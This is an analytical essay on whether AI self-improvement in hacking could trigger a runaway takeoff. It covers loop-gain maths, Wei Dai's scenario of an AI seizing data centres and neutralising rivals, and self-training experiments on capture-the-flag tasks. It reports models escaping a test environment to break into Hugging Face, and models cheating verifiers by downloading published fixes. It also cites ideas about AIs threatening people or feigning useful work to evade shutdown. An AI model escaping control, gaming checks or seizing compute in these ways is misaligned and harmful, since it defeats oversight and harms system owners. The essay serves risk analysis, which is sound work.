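# Whether AI That Improves Its Own Hacking Ability Could Set Off a Runaway Takeoff

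## What a runaway in hacking ability would mean

A runaway in hacking ability is a hypothetical process in which an AI system gets better at breaking into computers, uses what it gains to improve further, and so improves faster and faster without extra human input. It would be one kind of takeoff, a period in which AI ability rises much faster than before. The general idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A hacking runaway would start from one skill rather than from superiority at every intellectual task.

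By mid-2026 AI models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In July, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, OpenAI models escaped a test environment with restricted internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently on the wrong assumption that it stored material useful for the test. Nothing in that account suggests that the break-in made the models better at hacking. A runaway would require successful attacks to improve the attacker's own hacking ability, and most of the dispute is about whether they would and by how much.

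### How a break-in works

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that weakens its security. (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also uses the word for features and user errors.) An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Suppose a program copies whatever a visitor types into a fixed space in memory without checking the length. Someone who notices this has found a vulnerability. An attacker has an exploit after working out exactly what overlong text will make the machine run the attacker's commands instead of just crashing. Developing the exploit can be much harder than finding the vulnerability.

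The first computer an intruder breaks into is seldom the one they want. They then have to explore the network and move through other systems and accounts to reach their target, which MITRE, an American non-profit that publishes a standard catalogue of attack techniques, calls lateral movement. Often this takes no further exploit, because a password found on the first computer also works on the second. An intruder who logs in with real credentials and uses the network's own tools is also harder to detect. In an interview with the Max Planck Society, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy points out that a real attacker must also choose a target, get a first foothold and avoid detection.

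Hacking ability is how well a model finds flaws in computer systems and uses them to gain access, and a test may capture only part of it. In a capture-the-flag task (CTF), the model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a full multi-step attack. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, with data up to November 2025, described models that solved hard, well-defined puzzles but struggled with longer operations, where they had to keep to a plan over thousands of steps, remember the layout of the network and back out of dead ends. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a high CTF score is still weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole operation.

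### Models, agents and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

Training sets a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the model first learns from enormous quantities of text and other data, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. When an automatic check, called a verifier, can decide whether an answer is right, as in mathematics or programming, no person has to grade it.

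Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. More inference compute lets the owner run more copies of the model or give each copy longer to reason about a problem, which often produces better answers. The model's weights change only through training. Someone who suddenly acquired ten thousand extra chips could therefore run more copies the same day, but training a better model would take longer and might not succeed.

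A model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. In hacking, an agent guesses at a weakness, writes an exploit, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Holz summarizes the cycle as "plan, act, observe, correct". Repeating the cycle matters because first attempts at an attack rarely work.

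### Three loops that people run together

The term "recursive self-improvement" is too broad to be useful. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI ability, notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI development, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for a fully autonomous process. Talk of AI "hacking its way" to greater power is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to at least three different mechanisms.

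In the skill loop, a model gets better at hacking through self-training. It attempts many security tasks, and a verifier picks out the attempts that succeeded. Training on those attempts produces a model that can solve harder tasks, and its solutions become the training data for the next round. All of this can happen inside a developer's laboratory without harming anyone's computer.

In the compute loop, an AI system, or the person operating it, breaks into computers and uses them without the owners' permission. This captured compute runs more copies of the model, or perhaps trains a better one, and the stronger system breaks into more machines. A legal version of this loop already exists. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how AI companies earn revenue, spend it on chips, and use the chips to build and run models that earn more.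 Stealing compute instead of buying it would remove the need for money, but each round of the loop would depend on other people's poor security.

The research loop is the broadest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and how this workforce produces better AI systems. If this loop ran away with no increase in the number of chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours thinks this depends largely on whether doubling the research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Hacking ability would contribute to this loop only indirectly, if skill at finding flaws in code carries over to improving AI, or if better hacking supplies some other input that research needs.

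Evidence for one loop is not automatically evidence for another. If a model doubles its capture-the-flag (CTF) score by training itself, that is some evidence about the skill loop but almost none about whether the model could train its successor on stolen machines.

### Loop gain

How strong does a loop have to be? The useful quantity is the loop gain, g: the further percentage rise in ability that a 1% rise brings about in one turn of the loop. A first gain of 1% leads to a further g percent, that leads to g² percent, and so on. The total is

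S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its first term, 1, so S − gS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − g). This holds only if g is below 1. Otherwise the terms never shrink and the total grows without limit.

With g = 0.5 the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The loop doubles the original gain and then, for practical purposes, stops. With g = 1.1 each rise is a tenth larger than the one before it:

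| Rise number | g = 0.5: this rise | g = 0.5: total so far | g = 1.1: this rise | g = 1.1: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.75% | 1.21% | 3.31% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.94% | 1.46% | 6.11% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 2.00% | 2.36% | 15.9% |
| 20 | almost nothing | 2.00% | 6.12% | 57.3% |

The totals add the percentages without compounding them, which would make the larger totals even larger. The early rows look fairly similar, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart in time. A gain below 1 can still be worrying, because the loop multiplies the first improvement by ten at g = 0.9 and by a hundred at g = 0.99.

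A loop usually has several links, and its gain, g, is the product of their strengths. In an invented example of the compute loop, 1% more hacking ability yields 3% more captured compute, and 1% more compute adds 0.1% to hacking ability. The gain is then 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is low despite the strong first link because the second is weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this multiplication rule in its model of AI progress, and adds together the strengths of loops that feed the same quantity. Its measure differs slightly from g because it tracks how the rate of progress responds to the level already reached, but its threshold is also 1. Three loops with gains of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 would each die out alone, but together they would pass the threshold if their turns took about the same time.

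The gain can also change as the loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which a loop is strong enough to accelerate for a while but then reaches a limit. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can improve only twofold, however clever the system improving it.

Most familiar feedback loops have gains well under 1. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of teachers, who learn from other teachers without setting off runaway improvement in education. It also describes a hypothetical factory that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and leaves nothing to finance the next improvement.

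### Why fast growth is not enough

In a runaway, the doubling time keeps shrinking, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. For example, a quantity that doubles every six months grows exponentially, increasing fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five. World population growth was something like a runaway for a long stretch of history. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives figures of about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for successive doublings from the year 0, as more people produced more food and more ideas about how to grow it.

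People can sustain exponential growth from outside the loop by adding money, staff and chips. Suppose human investment adds 1% to ability in every turn, and a loop with g = 0.5 amplifies it. Growth settles at 2% a turn. An observer who sees only the 2% cannot tell whether a loop is contributing or investment supplies all of it. A shortening doubling time can also mislead, because when the loop first starts to operate, growth climbs from 1% to 1.5%, then 1.75%, on its way to 2%, and for those few turns it looks like the beginning of a runaway. Accelerating investment would produce the same pattern.

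For this reason Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining if progress would still speed up after developers stopped adding people and computers. No leading company is likely to run that experiment, so researchers have to estimate the answer one link at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that the diagram with arrows running in a circle "supplies no growth law by itself".

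The same progress can also look explosive on one measure of AI ability and quite ordinary on another. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that a measure of this kind could rise towards infinity merely because the model's reliability on a fairly narrow set of tasks was approaching 100%.

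The time each turn takes matters as much as the gain it brings. Ord compares the process to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross that distance before the next step can begin. AI loops are slower. Rewriting an agent's scaffolding may take seconds, but designing a better first stage of training takes months. The twenty rises in the table would take less than three weeks at one a day, and nearly two decades at one a year. Ord thinks it very unlikely that these times can fall to zero, and finds it plausible that a real takeoff would accelerate for a period, settle into a faster exponential, and level off as it neared some limit.

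### Three positions

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates two expectations that people often merge: that AI progress will jump, and that it will be fast but continuous. Applying this distinction to hacking and including the sceptics gives three positions.

- **Sudden jump:** once a system can capture computers faster than defenders can take them back, each break-in helps to pay for the next, and its power leaps within a short time.
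- **Fast climb:** self-training on tasks with automatic checks raises hacking ability very quickly, though through a series of models each somewhat better than the last.
- **Gradual growth:** the loops exist but their combined gain stays below 1, so hacking ability goes on rising at about the pace that human investment sustains.

Gradual growth in this sense can still be fast. A steady exponential with a short doubling time would transform computer security within a few years. 80,000 Hours reports that few people now expect AI in general to take off literally overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. A sudden jump through hacking is supposed to avoid these delays because the AI would use computers that other people have already built and switched on.

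The positions differ on three factual questions: whether hacking ability is rising faster than the growth in investment can explain, whether captured computers could make a model more capable or would only run more copies of it, and whether skill at hacking carries over into AI research, where experiments need chips as well as ideas. Much also depends on whether defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws, can get repairs onto real systems before attacks reach them, and on whether developers could break the loop before its gain reaches 1 by releasing models slowly and containing them well.

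## The argument that hacking could let AI seize computers and jump ahead

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for proposing the early digital currency b-money, gave the sudden-jump position a short and clear statement in August 2019. Dai suggested that AI ability would leap at the moment when a particular plan became likely to succeed. The plan goes roughly like this:

1. The AI breaks into somebody else's computing centre, by hacking or by phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or access).
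2. It expands into that centre, so that it now runs on more hardware.
3. The expanded AI is more capable, and uses its new ability to break into further centres, beginning with the worst protected and working up to the best.
4. It defends what it holds and works out how to take over or neutralize everyone else.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. The original system might be able to take over a badly run university cluster but not a big cloud company's data centre. The plan assumes that each capture improves the AI enough for it to manage the next one.

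Dai expected a jump because seizing computers is all or nothing. If an AI has a poor chance of success, the computers' owners will probably notice the intrusion, wipe the machines and go after whoever was responsible, so almost nobody tries and the few who do fail quickly. Hacking ability can therefore keep improving without anyone seeing a large seizure of computers, until one system passes the point at which the odds favour it and its gains compound. A system only slightly better at hacking than its predecessor could end up with thousands of times as many computers, and any leap in general ability would come afterwards, from those computers.

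### Where the idea came from

Readers soon pointed Dai to two earlier papers. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. Such a mind can make as many copies of itself as its hardware allows, and it could get more hardware by buying it or by hacking.

Sotala estimated that a single mind might make 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked machines. The calculation used 350,000 computers, the highest estimate for the size of a botnet, a network of computers under a criminal's control. Folding@home, a volunteer project, was getting about 10¹⁵ calculations a second from 290,000 computers, or some 3.4 billion from each. Sotala supposed that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful and that a mind would need 10¹³ calculations a second. The botnet could then supply about 1.2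 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, enough for 12,000 minds using 29 computers each. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Another study cited by Sotala found that botnets rarely had more than a few thousand effective members, and 3,000 computers would run only about a hundred copies.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) covers the seizure of computers in one sentence and a footnote, in a passage on hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines this as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone develops the software. As soon as one such system existed, there would probably be a great many. If the software arrived while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would start out rare. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's summary of a talk with Carl Shulman,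 argues along these lines that an early takeoff would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also treated hardware as a possible route to a fast takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he models a system's rate of improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Hardware might keep that difficulty low, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by acquiring more machines.

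In Sotala's two papers, an AI could gain more hardware and make more copies of itself by hacking. Dai added that the extra hardware would make the AI better at hacking, and that there is a threshold below which the attempt fails. One reader thought the first of these ideas was already implicit in the papers, and since at least 2008 other people had imagined an AI speeding up its own improvement by taking over poorly defended computers. The threshold is more distinctive, and Dai's case for a jump depends on it.

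### Why a slightly weaker AI does not use up the opportunity

Dai thought the hacking argument survives a good objection to the ordinary argument from hardware overhang. The ordinary argument is that an AI could jump ahead by making good use of a large stock of idle chips. Dai pointed out that somebody else will have built a slightly worse AI a little earlier, with poorer algorithms or less training data, and will already have put it on the same chips, so the better AI is only a small step up. But if the slightly worse AI had hacked into its computers, Dai thought, the owners would catch it and take them back, leaving them available to the first AI good enough to keep them.

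One reader was not convinced that the answer worked even against ordinary overhang. If the missing piece is a single insight, an AI built before it cannot use the spare chips well and an AI built after it can, with no intermediate stage. That is true of insights that come all at once, but Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a series of upgrades worth 1% each would bring a more gradual transition than one upgrade from the level of a chimpanzee to roughly that of a human.

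Leading developers have little idle hardware left to exploit. *Superintelligence 6* points out that if hardware is cheap and useful, a project would already be using a lot of it before its AI reached human level, as today's developers are. Dai's argument is about the remaining hardware, which other people own and guard.

Dai's all-or-nothing contrast is too sharp for ordinary computers, though. The criminals who ran the botnets in Sotala's estimate came nowhere near taking over the world, but they controlled and profited from large numbers of other people's machines, so a weak attacker can gain something. The contrast fits large computing centres better, because staff there monitor how the chips are used and a thousand missing ones would be hard to overlook.

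### The threshold in numbers

Suppose each copy of the AI makes n attempts to break into a new machine before defenders remove it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average it leaves

R = n × p

successors. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to describe how many people each patient infects. The copies dwindle if R is below 1 and multiply if it is above 1. At p = 0.01, a copy needs more than 100 attempts before defenders remove it. Defenders can lower p by making break-ins harder, or lower n by finding intruders sooner.

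The table fixes n at 100 and starts from a single copy. It assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that targets never run out.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | R | Average number of copies ever made | Chance that the copies die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.99% | 0.99 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | no limit | 82% |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | no limit | 41% |
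| 2% | 2 | no limit | 20% |

Below the threshold, the average total is 1/(1 − R), the same as for a feedback loop with a gain below 1. The last column comes from the equation x = (1 − p + px)ⁿ, where x is the chance of dying out. For that to happen, each of the n attempts must either fail or start a line of copies that itself dies out.

Dai is right that a small change in ability can make an enormous difference to the outcome. Raising p from 0.9% to 1.1% changes the result from an average of ten copies to a spread that can continue indefinitely. But a single copy that is only just above the threshold will usually die out through bad luck. Crossing the threshold matters much more for an attacker who can start again, because at R = 1.1 the chance that twenty separate launches all die out is about 2%.

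The table also suggests that defenders might get some warning. As p rises towards 1%, the average failed attempt grows from two copies to ten and then a hundred. Defenders would miss this only if, as Dai supposed, hardly anyone launched an attack below the threshold.

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have been far above the threshold for decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 machines within half an hour. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about sixteen doublings, and most of them happened in the first ten minutes. An earlier worm, Code Red, took fourteen hours to infect more than 359,000 machines.

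Neither worm got better at hacking as it spread. Every copy of Slammer exploited the same known flaw, and the worm ran short of machines that had it. R falls as a worm runs out of targets. Once it has infected 90% of the vulnerable machines, nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded at the start hit a machine that is already infected, so R is a tenth of its initial value.

### More copies or better ones

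An R above 1 gives an AI more copies of itself, but step 3 of Dai's plan requires more capable copies. The argument still needs an estimate of how much the captured compute would improve the AI's hacking ability.

Suppose a first wave of break-ins multiplies the AI's compute by k, and each 1% of extra compute raises its hacking ability by about e percent. The wave then multiplies ability by kᵉ. If the next class of targets takes h times as much ability to crack, the AI can continue only if kᵉ is at least h. If the wave multiplies compute by 1,000, ability doubles at e = 0.1, the value in the invented compute loop described earlier, and grows by a factor of 5.6 at e = 0.25. If the next targets require three times the ability, the AI gets stuck at e = 0.1 but moves up at e = 0.25, even though R for the first wave could be the same in both cases. The argument needs an estimate of e, but Dai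 did not give one.

Sotala gives a reason to expect a modest value. Captured compute comes as many separate processors, and some work does not divide well among processors. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can be divided, N processors speed it up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/N)

If 90% of a job can be divided, a thousand processors speed it up less than tenfold, because the remaining tenth still has to run in sequence. But Sotala also says that extra processors can let a mind follow more trains of thought at once or take on a larger problem. Searching for flaws is fairly well suited to parallel work, since different copies of an AI can examine different parts of a program.

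Making many attempts can also partly compensate for limited skill. If each of Sotala's 12,000 copies had a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking into a well-guarded centre, the chance that at least one would get in would be about 70%. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which is generous because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots, and competent guards would be on alert long before the last attempt.

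Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs might be able to overpower people through numbers alone, without being cleverer than them. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. But the scenario assumes that each copy can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Several hundred million copies of a system that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else could hack on a vast and frightening scale, but they would not be a leap in general ability.

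An AI running on stolen machines would also have other uses for them, such as attacking new targets and staying hidden. According to an analysis published by the Foresight Institute, AIs using stolen resources are unlikely to be able to devote more than 10% of them to basic research. At 10%, only 1,200 of Sotala's 12,000 copies would be working on improvements.

How much stolen compute helps also depends on who steals it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* remarks that theft would help a project of nine men in a basement but would barely help a government-funded Manhattan Project. If the nine men started with a hundred chips and stole a hundred thousand, they would have about a thousand times as much compute, but only as many chips as a leading developer. The more serious case is a leading developer's own model escaping with its weights, because it would start from the frontier. Even then,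 it would probably need roughly as many chips as the developer has to improve as fast as the developer's next model.

### Replies from the original discussion

One of Dai's readers recalled an objection, apparently from Paul Christiano, a prominent defender of gradual takeoff, that slightly less advanced systems will already be taking the easy targets, which Step 3 needs as its starting point. The same reader pointed out that the objection fails if AI progress is already discontinuous, because there would then be no slightly weaker systems to take those targets first, but admitted that this reply is circular.

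A better answer is that a computer one intruder broke into last year may well be open to another this year, unless its owner has repaired it. The objection therefore holds only if owners respond to early attacks by repairing their computers faster than hacking ability improves.

Another reader wondered whether an AI could take over a second computing centre before the owners of the first noticed and shut it down. In the formula, this is a doubt about n, since a copy that survives for an hour may not manage a hundred attempts. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get round a shutdown by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them, or by pretending to do useful work on a company's machines while doing something else. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AI with money could rent a large amount of computing power for a short time.

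These tricks would help copies survive, and so they help with R. They do less to help the AI improve, because it would have to keep a large number of chips hidden or defended for the weeks or months that training takes. An intruder could stay hidden long enough to spread but not long enough to train a successor.

Dai's scenario also assumes that attackers hold back when they are unlikely to succeed. A reader objected that some AIs will be far less cautious than people, and so might attack despite poor odds. The Hugging Face break-in lends this objection some support, because it did not depend on anyone judging beforehand that a takeover would succeed. If incautious AIs keep attempting attacks, people will see failed attempts well before any system reaches the threshold, and can use them to improve their defences. The threshold would still exist, but it would be less likely to surprise everyone.

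### A version with a weaker AI

Another of Dai's readers suggested that a fairly unimpressive AI could be dangerous if its hacking were good enough to snowball. A newer form of the argument involves a small model tuned for the first steps of acquiring compute, such as finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured cloud accounts and deceiving staff. The model is mediocre at most other things, and spreads as fast as it can copy itself. If the number of computers is fixed, a strain that takes over its rivals' machines to run copies of itself will outgrow one that leaves them alone. The attacker gains the compute that defenders lose, and can use it to train successors.

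This makes an R above 1 easier to believe, because it requires much less skill than taking over a well-run data centre. Getting from an R above 1 to better successors is harder. The competition it describes favours whichever strain copies itself fastest. A strain that set aside thousands of captured chips for months of training would spread more slowly than one that used every chip to attack, and could lose its machines to the faster strain before the training finished.

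## The argument that models can train themselves to hack better

A developer that trains a model to hack in its own laboratory has an easier time than an intruder with stolen chips, because nobody is trying to take the computers back and training can continue until the money runs out. The argument that hacking ability could improve quickly depends on the skill loop, in which a model trains on its own successful attempts.

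*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that security is unusually well suited to this kind of practice. An attacker who has got into a restricted account or read a secret message knows at once that the attack worked, and a simple program can usually check this too. An attacker can also repeat many tasks from the same starting point. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can crash and restart it ten thousand times. Attackers may also be able to afford a great deal of computation, since ransomware alone brings criminals more than a billion dollars a year, by an estimate the paper cites.

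Each round of practice may also start from better material than the last. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) argues this about language models in general, because an improved model writes better problems, gives more accurate guidance on its own attempts and makes fewer mistakes when checking its own training data.

Hacking ability could rise quickly without a runaway. If each round of training took a week and added less than the one before, ability could still rise a long way in a few months before levelling off. A runaway would require later rounds to add at least as much as the first.

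### How a check becomes a skill

Self-training can work even if the model rarely succeeds, since one success in twenty attempts still gives it an example to imitate. After training, the model succeeds more reliably at tasks it previously completed only occasionally.

Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attempt's advantage is

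A = R − (average R in the group)

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

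If the model solves a task with probability p, the average of A² in a large group is p(1 − p), which roughly measures how much there is to learn.

| Chance of solving the task (p) | p(1 − p) | Chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 2% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.25 | nearly 100% |
| 94% | 0.06 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 15% |

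Practice is therefore most useful on tasks of middling difficulty, and as the model improves it needs harder ones.

It also needs a verifier that is right nearly all the time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi's account of its latest models, describes one. The model receives a program with a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. A crash alone doesn't show that the model succeeded, because a large program can crash in dozens of ways, so the verifier checks whether the error's type and location match the record of the original flaw. This is a simple text comparison, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same crash.

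Models also learn to satisfy verifiers without doing the task. On programming exercises, Xiaomi's models sometimes downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of working out a fix themselves. Xiaomi had a separate agent search the exercises for such shortcuts, closed the ones the agent found, and repeated the search until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts.

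In CTFs, the retrieved flag shows that the model succeeded but not how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that developers can therefore turn an attempt into training data without anyone having examined the method. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the general problem that a model trained on accepted answers loses the errors its verifier can detect and keeps the rest. Exact checks reduce this danger, but they exist for only some parts of hacking. A program can tell immediately whether an input triggers a known flaw, but it may take weeks to learn whether an intruder has gone unnoticed.

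### The Princeton experiment

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker with very little money could improve an ordinary hacking agent. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and three collections of CTFs. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten broken tasks, they used 54 for practice and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional ones. They allowed no help from stronger models or outside information, so any improvement had to come from the model, its practice and the verifier.

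They tried five kinds of improvement:

| Improvement | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The number of fresh starts | Large gains, which shrink with each further attempt |
| Longer attempts | The number of steps in one attempt | First-attempt success on InterCode stopped rising at 40 steps |
| Prompt refinement | The instructions, to which the model adds advice after each failure | The largest gain for the money |
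| Self-training | The weights | Better scores on unseen tasks after training on 33 successful attempts |
| Workflow refinement | The scaffolding, which the model rewrites | Some better versions, with erratic results along the way |

Each method had a budget of 8 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks on its first attempt. The best method raised this to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

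The result is a serious warning about low-budget attacks, but it does not show that the model became 40% more skilled, because most of the gain came from repeated attempts. The 58% success rate is for one attempt, while the budget allowed up to 15 attempts with prompt refinement, in which the model gives itself advice, or 33 without it. Over ten attempts, the average number of unsolved tasks out of 36 fell from 16.2 to 6.7 with prompt refinement and from 15.1 to 7.3 with repetition alone, a final difference of less than one task.

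Wei and colleagues measure repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They ran each task k₀ = 12 times, counted the successes c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the twelve all failed. A task with 3 successes in 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%.

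The average pass@k over many tasks often follows a curve that Wei and colleagues take from earlier research:

R ≈ exp(a·k^−b)

Here a is negative and b is positive. (The paper gives b as negative too, apparently by mistake, since the curve would then fall as k rose.) Plain repetition on InterCode gave about 58% for one attempt and 80% for ten, which fits a = −0.54 and b = 0.38. The curve then reaches 84% at twenty attempts and 91% at a hundred. The first tenfold increase in attempts adds about 22 percentage points, and the second adds about 11.

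The returns diminish because the model solves the easier tasks early, and each attempt at the remaining ones has only a small chance of success. The curve also overstates success in the long run, because it approaches 100% however weak the model is, and some tasks may be entirely beyond the model's ability.

Of the five methods, self-training matters most to the skill loop. The model solved 33 of the 54 practice tasks in a single run, and five passes of training on those solutions improved its test score for every number of attempts that Wei and colleagues report. After ten passes, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts, because its answers had become too alike. Self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, and Wei and colleagues did only one round.

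### Larger models and more practice

Other early training experiments were small too. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old competition puzzles into practice environments and trained models on 486 successful attempts. The largest model, with 32 billion weights, rose from an average of 22.0% to 31.9% on the three collections that the Princeton group had used. Two other models had made the attempts, partly with the help of solutions published by human players, so this was not self-training. The trained model still outscored those two models, which got 24.5% and 30.3% without the published solutions.

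*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) came closer to the skill loop. The paper's Random-Crypto program generates code-breaking puzzles with fresh keys, so the supply is practically endless. After about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, a model with 8 billion weights solved roughly 90% of the easy test puzzles within eight attempts. The results table gives its starting score as 10%, but the introduction gives 35%. On a broader set of security puzzles, two versions of the training gained 11 points and a third gained 1. The broader set was a harsh test of transfer because most of its puzzles came with files that the agent could not handle well.

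In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues) still described agents trained specifically for hacking as underexplored. Soon afterwards, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reported on a small model that learned to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer. Its success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after it learned to imitate a teacher's attempts, and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Ten of the twelve test scenarios belonged to families it had seen in training, so the figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar problems.

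*Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports the work of a team of seven with 164,269 verified attempts, more than 300 times as many as CTF-Dojo. The team's three models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 real software flaws, and by 10.49% on CTFs. A small team can evidently make open-weight models much better at hacking. But the paper lists access to strong teachers among the main constraints on such work. A model that learns mostly from stronger models is catching up with them, so its progress does not show that the strongest model could improve itself further.

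Xiaomi's project was much larger and relied on reinforcement learning. Each training step covered 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. The table compares Xiaomi's previous large model with its new one and with Flash, a smaller version of the new one.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: set off a known flaw | 40.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
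| SEC Bench Pro: set off complex flaws from bug reports | 17.7 | 66.3 | 47.5 |
| ExploitBench: progress through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 47.9 | 25.3 |
| ExploitGym: produce a working exploit | 0.2 | 17.8 | 6.0 |

These are very large gains for one generation of models. Practice at hacking cannot explain all of this improvement, because only 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks were about security and Xiaomi also improved other parts of the training. The security tasks were similar to those in CyberGym, where the small model did as well as the large one. On ExploitGym, the small model scored only a third as high as the large one. Skill at triggering flaws evidently does not by itself give a model skill at exploiting them, and a larger model seems to gain more from the same practice.

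A trained model can also direct a stronger one. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to write short plans for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they left unchanged. On 200 CyberGym tasks held out of training, GPT-5.5 alone solved 23.5% on the first attempt and 63.0% within eight independent attempts. With notes on its earlier failures, it solved 77.0%. With both the notes and the planner, it solved 72.5% before the planner was trained and 84.5% afterwards, so the training added 12 points. The planner was trained only with a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, but its training also improved results with GPT-5.5.

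### Live targets

All these experiments let the model start again after a failure. Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a company that notices an attack may block the attacker's address. On such a target the model often gets only one useful attempt, so repetition and prompt refinement, which helped so much in the Princeton experiment, are of little use. GPT-5.5's score on CyberGym is nearly 40 percentage points lower with one attempt than with eight.

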